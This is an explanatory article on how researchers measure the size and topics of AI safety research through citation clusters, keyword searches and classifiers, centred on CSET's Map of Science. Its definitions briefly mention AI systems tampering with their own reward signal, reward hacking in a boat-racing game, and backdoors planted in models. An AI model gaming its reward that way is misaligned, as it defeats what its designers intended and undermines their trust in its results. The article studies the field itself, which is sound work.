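# Counting AI safety research: citation clusters, keywords and classifiers

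## What it means to map a research field by its papers

Bibliometrics is the measurement of research through its publications, citations, authors and wording. Since 2020, several groups have used it to study how large the field of AI safety is and what its papers are about, and their answers disagree. AI safety is, loosely, research meant to keep AI systems from causing harm. Published estimates of its share of AI research range from under 1 percent to over 8 percent. Some of that spread is real growth, because the estimates cover different years. Much of the rest comes from how each group chose which papers to search and which of those to count as safety research.

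### Corpus, share and delineation

A study's corpus is the set of papers it searches. The safety share is the number of safety papers divided by the number of papers in the corpus, so it can change even when the safety work does not. Suppose that 50 safety papers appeared last year, all at one conference that accepted 1,000 papers. The safety share is 5 percent if the corpus is that conference's papers, but 0.5 percent if the corpus is 10,000 papers from AI journals and conferences of every sort.

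Real corpora differ in this way. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), bases its safety figures on the English-language AI articles in a large database. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the database holds over 287 million scholarly publications. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, instead used 80,814 papers from five leading conferences. They argue that AI terms appear in so many disciplines that a keyword search of a large database brings in much peripheral work. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, also kept to conferences. They left out preprints, which researchers post online before peer review, partly to avoid counting the same work twice. Safety research that never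 reaches a conference is therefore missing from both the count of safety papers and the total it is compared with.

Once there is a corpus, someone has to decide which of its papers belong to the field, a step bibliometricians call delineation. *Bibliometric delineation of scientific fields* (Zitt, Lelu and colleagues, 2019) describes three ways to do it. An analyst can adopt a ready-made classification, such as the subject categories of a citation database. If no category fits, the analyst can write a search query with the help of experts, or have a computer group papers by the links between them and then pick out the relevant groups. Both of these alternatives need human judgement, mostly at the start for a query and at the end for grouping, when someone has to look at a cluster of papers and say what it is about.

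Every method requires judgement about which papers belong to the field, and there is no true border to check the result against. Zitt and colleagues treat drawing the border as a decision that sponsors, scientists and bibliometricians reach together, sometimes by negotiation.

### Five kinds of link

To group papers, a computer needs a measure of how closely any two are related. The five invented papers below show how much the grouping depends on the measure. Four are about the behaviour of neural networks, and paper E is about medical imaging.

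| Paper | Year | Subject | Cites | Keywords | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2014 | Altered pixels that fool an image classifier | none | adversarial examples | Ito |
| B | 2015 | Pictures of what a network's layers detect | none | visualisation | Banda |
| C | 2018 | Using such pictures to spot altered images | A, B | adversarial examples, visualisation | Banda, Cruz |
| D | 2025 | Looking inside a chatbot for signs that it ignores its users' wishes | B, C | alignment | Cruz, Dahl |
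| E | 2025 | Laying one brain scan exactly over another | none | alignment, brain scans | Dahl, Ito |

Direct citation links two papers when either one cites the other. It links A with C, B with C, B with D and C with D, and leaves the brain-scan paper unconnected, as a human reader would.

Co-citation links two papers when a later paper cites both. Small and Marshakova introduced the idea independently in 1973, as *Creativity in Science and the Link to Cited References* (2018) recounts. If paper C cites A and B, and D cites B and C, then A is linked to B and B to C. Nobody has cited D yet, so it is missing from the map, as is E. *A comparison of citation-based clustering and topic modeling for science mapping* (2023) points out that co-citation suits older literature and leaves out recent papers that haven't been cited yet. Recent papers make up a large share of AI safety research because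 the field has grown so fast.

Bibliographic coupling instead links papers that share references. C and D both cite B, so they have a coupling strength of 1. This strength stays fixed once both papers are published, because their reference lists don't change, whereas co-citation links keep accumulating for decades.

The three citation measures have compact definitions, which Waltman, Boyack and colleagues (2019), in *A principled methodology for comparing relatedness measures for clustering publications*, set out. Let c(i,j) equal 1 if paper i cites paper j, and 0 if it does not. Then for papers i and j:

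- direct citation = the larger of c(i,j) and c(j,i)
- bibliographic coupling = the sum over all papers k of c(i,k) × c(j,k)
- co-citation = the sum over all papers k of c(k,i) × c(k,j)

The sums run over every paper in the database, including those not on the map. In practice A and B would cite older work themselves, and could be coupled to other papers that cite the same work.

Papers can also be linked by shared words, without using citations. "Adversarial examples" links A with C, "visualisation" links B with C, and "alignment" links D with E, although it means agreement with human wishes in one paper and image matching in the other. Because words can have different meanings, Van Eck and Waltman (2017) prefer citations in *Citation-based clustering of publications using CitNetExplorer and VOSviewer*. They add that very general words carry little information about a paper's topic. According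 to Petrovich's *Science mapping*, words have an advantage where authors cite sparingly, as in applied research. A term co-occurrence map uses the same data, but its points are words instead of papers. It joins two words when they appear in the same title, abstract or keyword list, so paper C joins "adversarial examples" to "visualisation", and paper E joins "alignment" to "brain scans".

A co-authorship map links people who have written together, or papers that share an author. Paper A's only neighbour is E, a paper on brain scans that Ito worked on after writing A. Papers A and C share a subject and a citation, yet they are three steps apart on this map. Co-authorship is therefore a poor guide to topics but a sensible way to study who works with whom, which is why Roytburg and Miller used it to measure the distance between safety and ethics researchers.

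Studies disagree about which type of citation link gives the best groups. With no perfect classification to test against, Waltman and colleagues judged each citation measure by how similar the texts in its groups were. Bibliographic coupling did better than direct citation and co-citation, though an extended form of direct citation that draws on papers outside the set matched or slightly beat it. In 2017, Klavans and Boyack had used papers with very long reference lists as the standard and found that direct citation did better than the other two. The choice of standard affects the result, and Waltman and colleagues even prove that, under their method, no other measure can beat the one used as the standard.

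A citation cluster is a group of papers more densely linked by citations to one another than to the rest of the literature. One common algorithm finds clusters by maximising a score. For each pair of papers in the same cluster, it adds the pair's relatedness to the score and subtracts a fixed amount, γ (gamma), which the analyst sets. If we measure relatedness by direct citation in the invented set, each link is worth 1. With γ at 0.2, the best cluster is A, B, C and D, which has four links among six pairs and scores 4 − 6 × 0.2 = 2.8. With γ at 0.5, that cluster scores only 1, while B, C and D without A score 3 − 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The analyst's choice of γ therefore determines whether paper A counts as part of the field.

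This setting also has a large effect on real literature. Van Eck and Waltman ran a similar algorithm on astronomy papers and got 22 clusters at one value and 434 at another. They say that no value is best in general and advise users to try several. The algorithm did not assign 9,788 of their 111,616 papers to any cluster, because no chain of citations connected them to the main body of the literature.

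### Counting the mistakes

Delineation can miss papers that belong or include papers that don't. Suppose experts read 1,000 papers and find 50 on safety. The same 1,000 then go through a classifier, a model that labels each paper as inside or outside a category, usually from its title and abstract.

| | Experts: safety | Experts: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: safety | 40 | 20 | 60 |
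| Classifier: other | 10 | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the fraction of papers labelled safety that meet the definition. If a classifier labels 60 papers as safety and 40 of them meet the definition, its precision is 67 percent. Recall is the fraction of papers meeting the definition that the classifier finds. If 50 papers meet the definition and the classifier finds 40 of them, its recall is 80 percent. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.73 here, and it is low if either one is low.

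For estimating the share of papers that are about safety, the ratio of recall to precision matters more than either number alone. The classifier labels 6 percent of papers as safety research when the true share is 5 percent, an overestimate by a factor of recall divided by precision, or 0.80 ÷ 0.67 = 1.2. A mediocre classifier can therefore give the right share if it misses as many safety papers as it wrongly includes, even though its list of papers is full of errors.

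Precision also depends on how rare the target is. If this classifier kept the same error rates in a corpus where only 10 papers in 1,000 concern safety, it would find 8 of them and wrongly add about 21 others, and its precision would fall to about 28 percent. Precision measured on a test sample rich in safety papers will therefore overstate the method's precision on a whole literature. Low figures can also mislead when they aren't compared with chance. Khanbayov and Kurban tested a method for predicting which AI topics were about to surge, and its precision was 27 percent, twice the 13.5 percent expected from picking topics at random.

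Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two labellers after removing the agreement expected by chance. In the table, the classifier and the experts agree on 970 papers, or 97 percent. Both put nearly every paper under "other", so two labellers assigning labels at random, at the same rates, would still agree 89.6 percent of the time. Kappa is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain: (0.970 − 0.896) ÷ (1 − 0.896) = 0.71. A labeller who marked every paper "other" would agree with the experts 95 percent of the time but have a kappa of zero.

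In *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), two language models judged whether safety or ethics was a main goal of a paper or only a side note. They agreed on 85 percent of papers, but kappa was only 0.46 because about three-quarters of the papers passed the test, so much of the agreement would be expected by chance. Another statistic, less sensitive to lopsided categories, was 0.79. Neither statistic measures whether the models were right, since both models can make the same mistake. A human check of 34 disagreements favored the study's main model in 29, which is reassuring about those papers, but the check did not cover papers on which the models agreed.

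### What goes under the name of safety

Four areas of research recur in the counts. The definitions of the first three follow *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), a CSET study of citation clusters.

Robustness is a system's ability to keep working under attack or in conditions unlike those it was trained in. A typical paper might show that a few small stickers make a vision system read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Interpretability is research into how a model produces its outputs, for example by making pictures of the patterns that each layer of an image classifier responds to. Reward learning covers ways for a system to infer its objective from people instead of having it specified. A paper in this area might describe training a chatbot on people's choices between pairs of answers. This technique is called reinforcement learning from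 human feedback (RLHF), and *Technical AI Safety Research Taxonomy Attempt 2025* files it under value learning.

Catastrophic-risk research covers very large harms, such as loss of control over AI or its use to build biological weapons. A study in this area could test whether a language model gives a novice real help in making a pathogen. The area overlaps with the others because it is defined by the size of the harm, while each of them is defined by a technical problem. For example, a paper on finding signs of deception inside a model could be both interpretability and catastrophic-risk research.

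Bibliometricians normally hope to find a field's papers under an existing heading, but ETO found no authoritative journal of AI safety, no single category for it in the leading research repositories, and no accepted standard for what counts as AI safety research. It therefore wrote its own deliberately broad definition, and it asks readers to treat the resulting numbers as estimates.

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds nearly universal agreement in the field that safety research tries to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, but the definitions it collects differ in scope. CSET's covers unintended behaviour in machine-learning systems, while Wikipedia's also includes deliberate misuse. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) reserves "safety" for avoiding unintended harm where no attacker is present, and notes that influential reports use the word for the full spectrum of risks from advanced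 AI. The stop-sign paper presumably belongs to security under the narrow definition, but Toner and Acharya treat it as a textbook case of robustness, and therefore of safety.

Research communities can also use different words for a shared problem. Ethics researchers write about transparency and safety researchers about interpretability, but Roytburg and Miller observe that both are dealing with opaque models.

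### Label, topic and motive

A safety paper can be defined as one that uses the label "AI safety", one on a topic that someone calls safety, or one whose authors were motivated by safety. Enough papers fit one definition but not another that the choice changes the count.

Labels change with fashion and politics. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* records that in 2025 the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart also dropped "Safety" from its name. If researchers also drop the term "AI safety", a search for it will show a decline even if the research itself hasn't changed.

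Topics are steadier, but they can spread beyond the field where they began. RLHF began as a safety idea and became a standard step in building chatbots. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts 25 preprints on RLHF in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, and attributes the growth to RLHF no longer being a safety topic. It also dropped its search for the word "interpretability" on its own, because the search was matching almost all of general machine learning.

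Motive is closest to what people usually mean when they ask how much effort goes into safety, and it is the hardest to observe. Toner and Acharya left out a cluster of research on "disentanglement", which trains models whose internal parts correspond more clearly to features of the world. The work helps interpretability, but researchers often pursue it for other reasons. Researchers also sometimes leave a safety motive partly unstated. Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) with three colleagues for an academic audience. He later explained that much of that audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk, so a later post presented many of the same research areas from that angle. A method that scores motive from abstracts, as Silva's does, can only score the motive that authors chose to state.

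The three counts can give very different results for the five invented papers. If only D uses the phrase "AI safety" in its abstract, the safety share of the set is 20 percent by label. The share is 80 percent by topic, since A, B, C and D all concern robustness, interpretability or alignment. If Ito was just curious about vision in 2014 and Banda wanted a more accurate classifier in 2015, then only C and D were written for the sake of safety, and the share is 40 percent by motive.

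## Finding safety research through citation clusters

A keyword search finds only papers that use the right words. Citation clusters can group papers that use different words, because researchers who work on the same problem tend to cite each other whatever they call it. CSET's Map of Science sorts papers from every discipline into tens of thousands of citation clusters and draws each cluster as a dot near those it is most strongly linked to. Toner and Acharya searched this map for safety research and identified eight clusters containing 15,197 papers.

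### How the Map of Science groups papers

Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021) built the first version of the map, described in *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*, by merging four databases, one of them Chinese, and removing duplicates. This left 238 million documents, but fewer than half were articles with at least one citation or reference on record, and the rest can't be placed on a citation map.

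The clustering started with the 55 million articles that cite another article and are cited themselves. The Leiden algorithm searched for the division of these articles with the highest modularity, which is the density of citation links inside clusters minus the density expected under random assignment. A resolution setting controls how large the clusters grow, like γ in the invented example. Rahkovsky and colleagues tried 20 starting values and chose a resolution that brought the average cluster close to their target of several hundred papers. They then dissolved every cluster with fewer than 50 papers, because the small ones were unstable, which left 126,915 clusters. They assigned each leftover paper to the cluster with which it shared the most citation links. A new paper that nobody has cited can still appear on the map because its own references link it to a cluster.

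The target cluster size determines how narrow a cluster's topic will be, and a field with thousands of papers may well fall into several clusters. In one quality check, the team took 1.6 million articles with between 100 and 1,000 references, assumed that each was a review of one coherent topic, and measured what share of its references were in the same cluster as the review. The average was 24 percent. Reviews also cite background work, so some of the other 76 percent belongs in other clusters, but a single cluster seems to hold only part of what a specialist would call one topic.

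That average barely changed when the team repeated the clustering from different random starting points, but the make-up of the AI clusters was less stable. The team also used a formula to forecast which clusters would grow unusually fast. Its accuracy score ranged from 0.08 to 0.43 on AI clusters, compared with 0.16 to 0.19 on all clusters. Rahkovsky and colleagues attribute most of this variation to AI clusters changing composition between runs.

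To tell which clusters are about AI, CSET used a classifier trained on preprints whose authors had filed them under AI or closely related headings. The classifier labels English-language papers from their titles and abstracts, and a keyword query does the same for Chinese ones. CSET uses these labels to calculate the percentage of AI papers in each cluster, as *Creating a Map of Science and Measuring the Role of AI* explains. Toner and Acharya considered only clusters where this was at least 50 percent. *Locating AI Research in the Map of Science* reports that computer science accounts for 95 percent of the clusters that are 50 to 75 percent AI, but only 59 percent of those that are 10 to 25 percent AI. The 50 percent rule therefore removes much of the work on the border with medicine, engineering or social science. It also removed a cluster on AI risks and futures, which Toner and Acharya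 noticed and described separately.

### From keywords to eight clusters

Toner and Acharya took their search terms from three summaries of the field: a blog post by DeepMind researchers, a list of example topics for a fellowship run by the funder Open Philanthropy, and a literature review on the safety of artificial general intelligence. The terms therefore reflect how people already concerned with AI safety described it around 2018.

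| Area | Search terms |
|---|---|
| Robustness | adversarial example, adversarial learning, machine learning security, safe exploration, safety margin, error correction, graceful degradation, failsafe (three spellings) |
| Interpretability | any word beginning "interpretab" or "explainab", transparency |
| Reward learning | reward learning, value learning, inverse reinforcement learning, imitation learning, human feedback, scalable supervision, corrigibility, wireheading, specification gaming |
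| General | artificial general intelligence, superintelligence, AI alignment |

Some of these terms are rare outside safety research. "Corrigibility" is a system's tendency to accept correction, and "wireheading" is when a system tampers with its own reward signal instead of doing its task. Others, such as "error correction" and "transparency", appear in many kinds of research.

The search then went through these steps:

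1. Toner and Acharya listed every cluster in which at least 5 percent of papers contained a search term and at least 50 percent were AI papers. There were 42, out of nearly 2,000 clusters that met the AI condition.
2. They read the titles of 20 to 30 recent papers from each cluster, choosing the most cited papers, those with the most citation links inside the cluster, and reviews. They dropped 29 clusters that were mainly about something else, such as electronic health records, visual navigation or spelling correction (which "error correction" probably brought in). This left 13.
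3. They read the titles and abstracts of a random sample of papers from each of the 13 clusters and estimated what proportion was relevant to safety. They kept the eight clusters where the estimate was at least 40 percent.

The 5 percent threshold is low because the keywords only had to identify possible clusters. Citations brought papers with other wording into each listed cluster, and two rounds of reading removed clusters that the keywords had matched by accident.

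*Who Cares About Trust?* (Toney and Probasco, 2023), a later CSET study, shows how much citation clusters can add to a keyword search. It looked for papers on trustworthy AI using 13 terms such as "robustness", "safety" and "security". In a large cluster on adversarial attacks, only half of the papers used any of these terms in their title or abstract. Toner and Acharya had judged 96 percent of the papers in that cluster's closest predecessor to be about robustness, so a search for the terms alone would presumably have missed close to half of this work. Toney and Probasco also found that the share of the cluster's papers using one of the terms rose from 25 to 57 percent after about 2017, so a count of only those papers would have grown more than twice as fast as the cluster.

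### What the eight clusters contain

| Area | Cluster | Main subject | Papers | Estimated relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3735 | Creating adversarial examples and defending against them | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | 48621 | Adversarial examples, data poisoning and backdoors, with some cybersecurity | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | 83739 | Testing and verifying machine-learning systems | 781 | 79% |
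| Interpretability | 9891 | Making models easier to understand, especially neural networks | 3,521 | 86% |
| Interpretability | 17893 | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
| Reward learning | 5424 | Robots learning from people and working with them | 2,252 | 68% |
| Reward learning | 24156 | Learning from behaviour, feedback and demonstrations | 1,352 | 81% or 56% |
| Reward learning | 78510 | People training robots by teaching and feedback | 435 | 62% or 59% |

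Adversarial examples are inputs designed to make a model fail, like the altered pixels in paper A of the invented set. Data poisoning corrupts the training data, and a backdoor is a hidden trigger planted in a model during training.

Robustness has 6,154 papers, or 40 percent of the total. Interpretability has 5,004 (33 percent) and reward learning has 4,039 (27 percent). These figures include every paper in a cluster, relevant or not, so multiplying each cluster's size by its estimated relevance gives a better idea of each area's share. Cluster 3735, for example, contributes 4,406 × 0.96, or about 4,230 relevant papers.

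This calculation is complicated by the original brief's main text and appendix, which give different estimates of relevance for two of the reward-learning clusters: 81 and 56 percent for cluster 24156, and 62 and 59 percent for cluster 78510. The brief does not explain the difference. Toner and Acharya chose their samples to give a margin of error of 10 percentage points, which requires at most about 96 papers per cluster. The 3-point gap is well within that margin, but the 25-point gap is too large for sampling error alone to explain. It could be a typing error, or one of the figures could reflect an earlier, stricter or looser definition of reward learning.

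| Area | All papers | Relevant papers, main-text figures | Relevant papers, appendix figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 6,154 (40%) | 5,640 (44%) | 5,640 (46%) |
| Interpretability | 5,004 (33%) | 4,200 (33%) | 4,200 (34%) |
| Reward learning | 4,039 (27%) | 2,896 (23%) | 2,545 (21%) |
| Total | 15,197 | 12,736 | 12,385 |

Weighting by relevance moves some of the total from reward learning to robustness and leaves interpretability at about a third. The discrepancy affects about 350 papers and changes no share by more than roughly 2 points. Sampling error is also too small to change the order of the three areas. Even if every robustness estimate were 10 points too high and every interpretability estimate 10 points too low, robustness would still have about 5,000 papers and interpretability about 4,700.

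The eight clusters have a precision of 84 percent based on the main-text figures and 81 percent based on the appendix figures. Both percentages depend on the judgement of the people who read the samples, and the brief reports no measure of agreement between readers, such as kappa.

### The weight of adversarial examples

Cluster 3735, which is almost entirely about adversarial examples, contains about 4,230 relevant papers. That is three-quarters of the relevant robustness papers, and as many as in all of interpretability. The other two robustness clusters also contain some work on adversarial examples.

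The robustness clusters were also very young, with almost no papers before *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* appeared in 2014. That paper showed that changes too small for a person to see could make an image classifier label a school bus and a fluffy white dog as ostriches. A follow-up paper in 2015 offered an explanation and had over 6,000 citations by the time of the count. Publication increased sharply around 2017. Toner and Acharya wonder whether the topic's prestige led researchers to neglect related problems.

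Toner and Acharya's search terms make this hard to judge. Robustness also covers accidental failures under unfamiliar conditions, a problem usually called "distributional shift". They left that phrase out of their search because researchers use it across many areas of machine learning. Three of their robustness terms concern deliberate attacks. A cluster about unfamiliar conditions could make the list only if at least 5 percent of its papers used one of the other terms.

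Later versions of the map did include such clusters. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, published in 2024, includes out-of-distribution detection (recognising inputs unlike the training data) among the notable clusters of safety research. Toney and Probasco found another on how models can estimate their own uncertainty. The search therefore likely explains some of the dominance of adversarial examples. They would probably still dominate in a wider search, but by less. If the search had missed 2,000 relevant papers on unfamiliar conditions, for instance, cluster 3735 would still make up 55 percent of robustness research.

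### Who publishes what

The United States led in all three areas. In robustness, American and Chinese output grew rapidly between 2018 and 2020, but the United States was still clearly ahead. In interpretability, the European Union was a close second and China was much further behind. The EU was also second in reward learning, though its output had grown little in recent years, and China had risen to third.

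Toner and Acharya show these patterns in charts. Rahkovsky and colleagues give percentages for three clusters on similar subjects, which may or may not be the same ones:

| Cluster subject | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial neural networks | 36% | 15% | 24% |
| Interpretable machine learning | 32% | 32% | 9% |
| Imitation learning | 44% | 22% | 9% |

The percentages fit the charts well. A paper with authors in two regions counts toward both, and the percentages exclude papers with no recorded country, which made up 39 percent of all papers on the map.

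The General Data Protection Regulation, the privacy law that the EU adopted in 2016, may be one reason for Europe's interest in interpretability. Lawyers disagree about whether it gives people a right to an explanation of decisions made by a machine-learning model, but Toner and Acharya suggest that the prospect of having to provide explanations may have encouraged research. They don't test this, and the timing is weak evidence because interpretability research was also growing quickly elsewhere.

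Searching in English might explain China's low output in interpretability, but Toner and Acharya found no further clusters when they repeated some searches with Chinese translations of their terms. They concluded that Chinese researchers either publish this work in English or cite enough English-language papers to fall into the same clusters. However, the relevance estimates come only from papers with English titles and abstracts.

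### Reward learning or robotics?

All three reward-learning clusters are about how people and robots interact. This makes some sense, because reward learning mostly uses reinforcement learning, and researchers had used it most in robotics. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. But because the clusters focused on robots, Toner and Acharya were unsure whether they were about safety.

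Inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system observes behaviour and infers what goal would explain it, is a clear case of reward learning. Toner and Acharya excluded work on robots' facial expressions and on how people react to different kinds of robot. Learning from demonstrations, or imitation learning, in which a robot watches a person do something and tries to copy it, was harder to classify because a robot can copy a movement without inferring what the person wants. Toner and Acharya counted this work but call the decision borderline, and they say that much of the research in these clusters seemed to have other aims, such as making robots more responsive to individual users.

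Whether to count imitation as safety research matters much more than the discrepancy between the main text and the appendix. Most of cluster 5424, the largest of the three, is about learning from demonstrations. Without that cluster, reward learning falls from 23 percent of the relevant papers to 12 percent using the main-text figures, or 9 percent using the appendix figures. This is a rough test, since cluster 5424 contains other work and the remaining clusters also include work on demonstrations. Still, excluding imitation would reduce reward learning from about a quarter of the total to perhaps a tenth.

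The history of the clusters also suggests that they grew out of robotics. Their most cited work is a 2009 survey of robots learning from demonstration, followed by papers on inverse reinforcement learning from 2004 and 2000. They had steady publications in the early 2010s, when the robustness clusters were nearly empty. If concern about safety had created this literature, it would probably be younger.

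The search may also have missed reward learning research unrelated to robots. Toner and Acharya note that some of it could be in clusters on reinforcement learning with deep neural networks, which they would not have counted as safety clusters. The figure for reward learning therefore probably includes work with no safety motive and omits work that has one, and it is unclear which error is larger.

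### What the search missed

The count excludes papers in clusters that are mostly about other subjects. Toney and Probasco counted the clusters that contained at least one AI paper using a given term, which gives an idea of how widely the excluded papers might be spread.

| Term | Clusters with at least one AI paper using it |
|---|---|
| Reliability | 15,103 |
| Safety | 9,120 |
| Robustness | 8,758 |
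| Interpretability | 4,070 |
| Explainability | 1,802 |
| Fairness | 958 |

"Robustness" appears in more than twice as many clusters as "interpretability". Many papers that use the word only mention that a method is robust, so the table exaggerates how much research is scattered. But it still suggests that interpretability has become a speciality whose researchers cite each other, while many people work on robustness as part of another problem. A cluster search will find a larger fraction of a speciality than of research spread across other topics, so the count may understate robustness more than interpretability, even though robustness already ranks first.

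It is easier to check what happened near the end of the search. The five clusters that Toner and Acharya rejected after sampling were all candidates for interpretability:

| Cluster | Main subject | Papers | Estimated relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48185 | Data visualisation and interactive tools, some interpretability | 864 | 28% |
| 112039 | Natural-language processing | 548 | 16% |
| 76510 | Robot movements that people can anticipate | 539 | 16% |
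| 86537 | No coherent theme | 485 | 15% |
| 118744 | Disentanglement | 339 | 12% |

Together they contain about 530 relevant papers, and including these would raise interpretability's share of the total from 33 to 36 percent. Any threshold between 28 and 56 percent would have selected the same eight clusters, because no cluster had an estimated relevance in that range.

It was less clear how to label the papers. The natural-language cluster includes research on how neural networks represent language, which helps people both understand the networks and build better ones. Toner and Acharya call their estimate for this cluster especially tentative. Motive is again a problem in the disentanglement cluster. If we counted every paper in both clusters as relevant, interpretability would rise to 37 percent and robustness would fall to 41 percent, but the order of the categories would not change.

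The largest gap in the evidence comes from an earlier step, where Toner and Acharya rejected 29 clusters after reading the titles of each cluster's most prominent recent papers, which may differ from the rest. They did not sample for relevance in these clusters or in those that failed the keyword test, so the search's recall is unknown. They say their clusters are not a comprehensive sample, and the same caution applies to their estimate from these clusters that safety makes up under 1 percent of AI research.

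### The map since 2021

The eight clusters no longer exist because CSET rebuilt the map in August 2021, using more data and a more stable clustering method. Toner and Acharya had already chosen their clusters but had not yet published, so they listed the most similar new cluster for each old one to help readers follow up the results.

Toney and Probasco searched the rebuilt map with terms from a risk framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and kept clusters in which at least 25 percent of papers used one. Their 18 clusters included the closest matches to all three robustness clusters and to the larger interpretability cluster, so two keyword lists with different origins had led to some of the same research. None of the reward-learning clusters reappeared, but the new list had no term that would have found them. Its terms "fairness" and "privacy" also led to clusters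 on algorithmic fairness, on word associations that reflect gender bias, and on training a shared model without pooling people's data. ETO's *Who cares about trust?* counted 29,858 articles in the 18 clusters over five years, nearly twice the total in Toner and Acharya's eight.

Cluster 86537 changed much more. Toner and Acharya had rejected it as a jumble that included papers on negotiation and English classes. Its closest match on the rebuilt map is a cluster that Toney and Probasco describe as explainable reinforcement learning. If Toner and Acharya had searched a few months later, their results might have included a sixth cluster, on interpretability or reward learning, instead of the jumble.

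CSET rebuilt the map again in December 2023, with over 85,000 clusters, and in December 2025, with nearly 92,000. According to ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science*, clusters based on citations alone sometimes combined very different subjects because one paper happened to cite another. The 2025 version therefore also links papers with similar titles and abstracts, as measured by a language model. To make the clusters more stable, ETO ran the clustering five times and discarded any citation link whose two papers landed in the same cluster fewer than three times. On average, fewer than 1 percent of articles now switch clusters from one run to the next.

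The clusters are stable, but they lag behind a field that moves this fast. ETO forms them without papers less than about 1,000 days old, then adds each newer paper to the cluster it is most strongly connected to. No paper published after spring 2023 can therefore have shaped the current clusters. A line of safety research that began later will appear inside an older cluster, however large it has become, until a future rebuild places it in its own.

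The 40, 33 and 27 percent split is therefore a historical result, describing the literature up to about 2021, before chatbots brought reinforcement learning from human feedback into general use. Research on that technique has grown fast since then, so reward learning in particular would look different today.

In 2026, ETO's *Hot research topics in AI and cybersecurity* identified 84 clusters on the current map that were relevant to both subjects, eight of them large and growing fast. The fastest-growing of the eight was "Security and Safety of Language Models", which ranked above 99.97 percent of all clusters on the map for growth. The largest, with 5,020 papers in five years, was about privacy and security when training a model on data that stays with its owners. Because the search was limited to cybersecurity, it does not show how much work now goes into interpretability or reward learning.

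The map also has an AI safety filter, which returns every cluster where at least 10 percent of recent articles are about safety. This threshold is much lower than the 40 percent that Toner and Acharya used. ETO relies on labels already attached to the articles instead of having someone read a sample, so the filter's results depend on how well those labels identify safety research.

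## Finding safety research through keywords

Most bibliometric studies of AI safety start with a keyword search, because every large database supports keyword search and other researchers can repeat it. A query joins words or phrases with AND and OR, and the database returns the papers that match. An asterisk stands for any ending, so "safe*" matches "safety" and "safer".

Researchers have chosen very different search terms. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, wrote a separate query for each of 13 topics. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, ran one broad query and then read the results. Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, searched for two phrases, which Juric and colleagues had used for only one of their topics.

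| Study | Databases | Papers up to | Query | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juric and colleagues | Scopus, Web of Science, Google Scholar | 2019 | 13 queries, such as "AI" with "safe exploration" | Thousands of papers |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Scopus, Web of Science | November 2023 | An AI term, with safe*, robust* or align*, and a word such as "design" or "deploy*" | 2,666 papers, plus 117 found by following citations; 383 after reading |
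| Azmi and colleagues | Scopus | June 2025 | "AI safety" or "safe AI" | 608 papers |

### Words with other meanings

A search for "align*" finds work on aligning AI with human wishes, but also work on matching images (such as paper E in the invented set) or stretches of DNA. "Robust*" matches any abstract that calls its method robust. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh kept only 14 percent of their candidates after reading them. Their review excluded work that applied to a single domain, so some of the rejected papers were about safety, but the raw search clearly had low precision.

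Juric and colleagues narrowed their queries to avoid stray matches. For value alignment, they required "value alignment" or "alignment problem" together with "artificial" and "ethics". They adjusted the queries until about 90 percent of the results they sampled were relevant. This measured precision, but they had no equivalent measure of recall. For example, a paper on learning a robot's goals from human choices would not match the value alignment query unless it also mentioned ethics. They dropped verifiability, the question of whether people can check that a system meets its requirements, because they could not find a query that gave clean results.

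CSET examined multiple meanings more systematically. Probasco, Toney and Curlee (2023), in *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI*, searched 2,324,124 AI papers from 2010 to 2021 for the 13 trust terms that Toney and Probasco later used to find clusters. They found at least one term in 322,209 papers, or 14 percent. They had already dropped "valid" and "accurate" because these matched too much ordinary AI research. They then read the titles and abstracts of the 50 most cited papers from 2021 for each remaining term.

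| Term | How the 50 papers used it |
|---|---|
| Safety | About half concerned the safety of AI; the rest used AI to make something else safer |
| Security | About half applied AI to security problems, and eight mentioned security only in passing |
| Reliability | About a third used AI to make something else more reliable |
| Resilience | About a third used AI to make something else more resilient |
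| Bias | Nearly two-thirds meant a technical property of an algorithm, not discrimination |
| Privacy | Nearly all concerned protecting the data of users or devices |

One "safety" paper was about detecting whether people are wearing safety helmets. A "security" paper mentioned food security as a reason to monitor crops, and a "resilience" paper was about monitoring pigs. The most cited papers may not be typical, and a sample of 50 gives a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Even so, a count of AI papers containing "safety" could easily be twice the number of papers about the safety of AI.

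Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search probably had a further restriction that their account of the method does not describe. Robustness and safety were two of CSET's three most common terms, so a query for "safe*" or "robust*" in AI research should return far more than 2,666 papers.

A keyword's unintended meanings cause fewer errors when it is used to identify clusters rather than individual papers. Toney and Probasco worried that clusters with "safety" or "security" as the leading term might be about helmets and similar subjects. They checked the most referenced papers and found that all of these clusters were relevant. Papers on helmets and crops cite different literatures, so they are unlikely to make up a quarter of any one cluster.

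### Papers that use other words

Reward hacking occurs when a system earns a high reward without doing what its designers intended, as when a program playing a boat-racing game circles to collect points and never finishes the race. A paper can describe this in terms of rewards and policies without using the word "safety". Azmi and colleagues' query would miss such a paper, but Juric and colleagues searched for "reward hacking" and three similar phrases.

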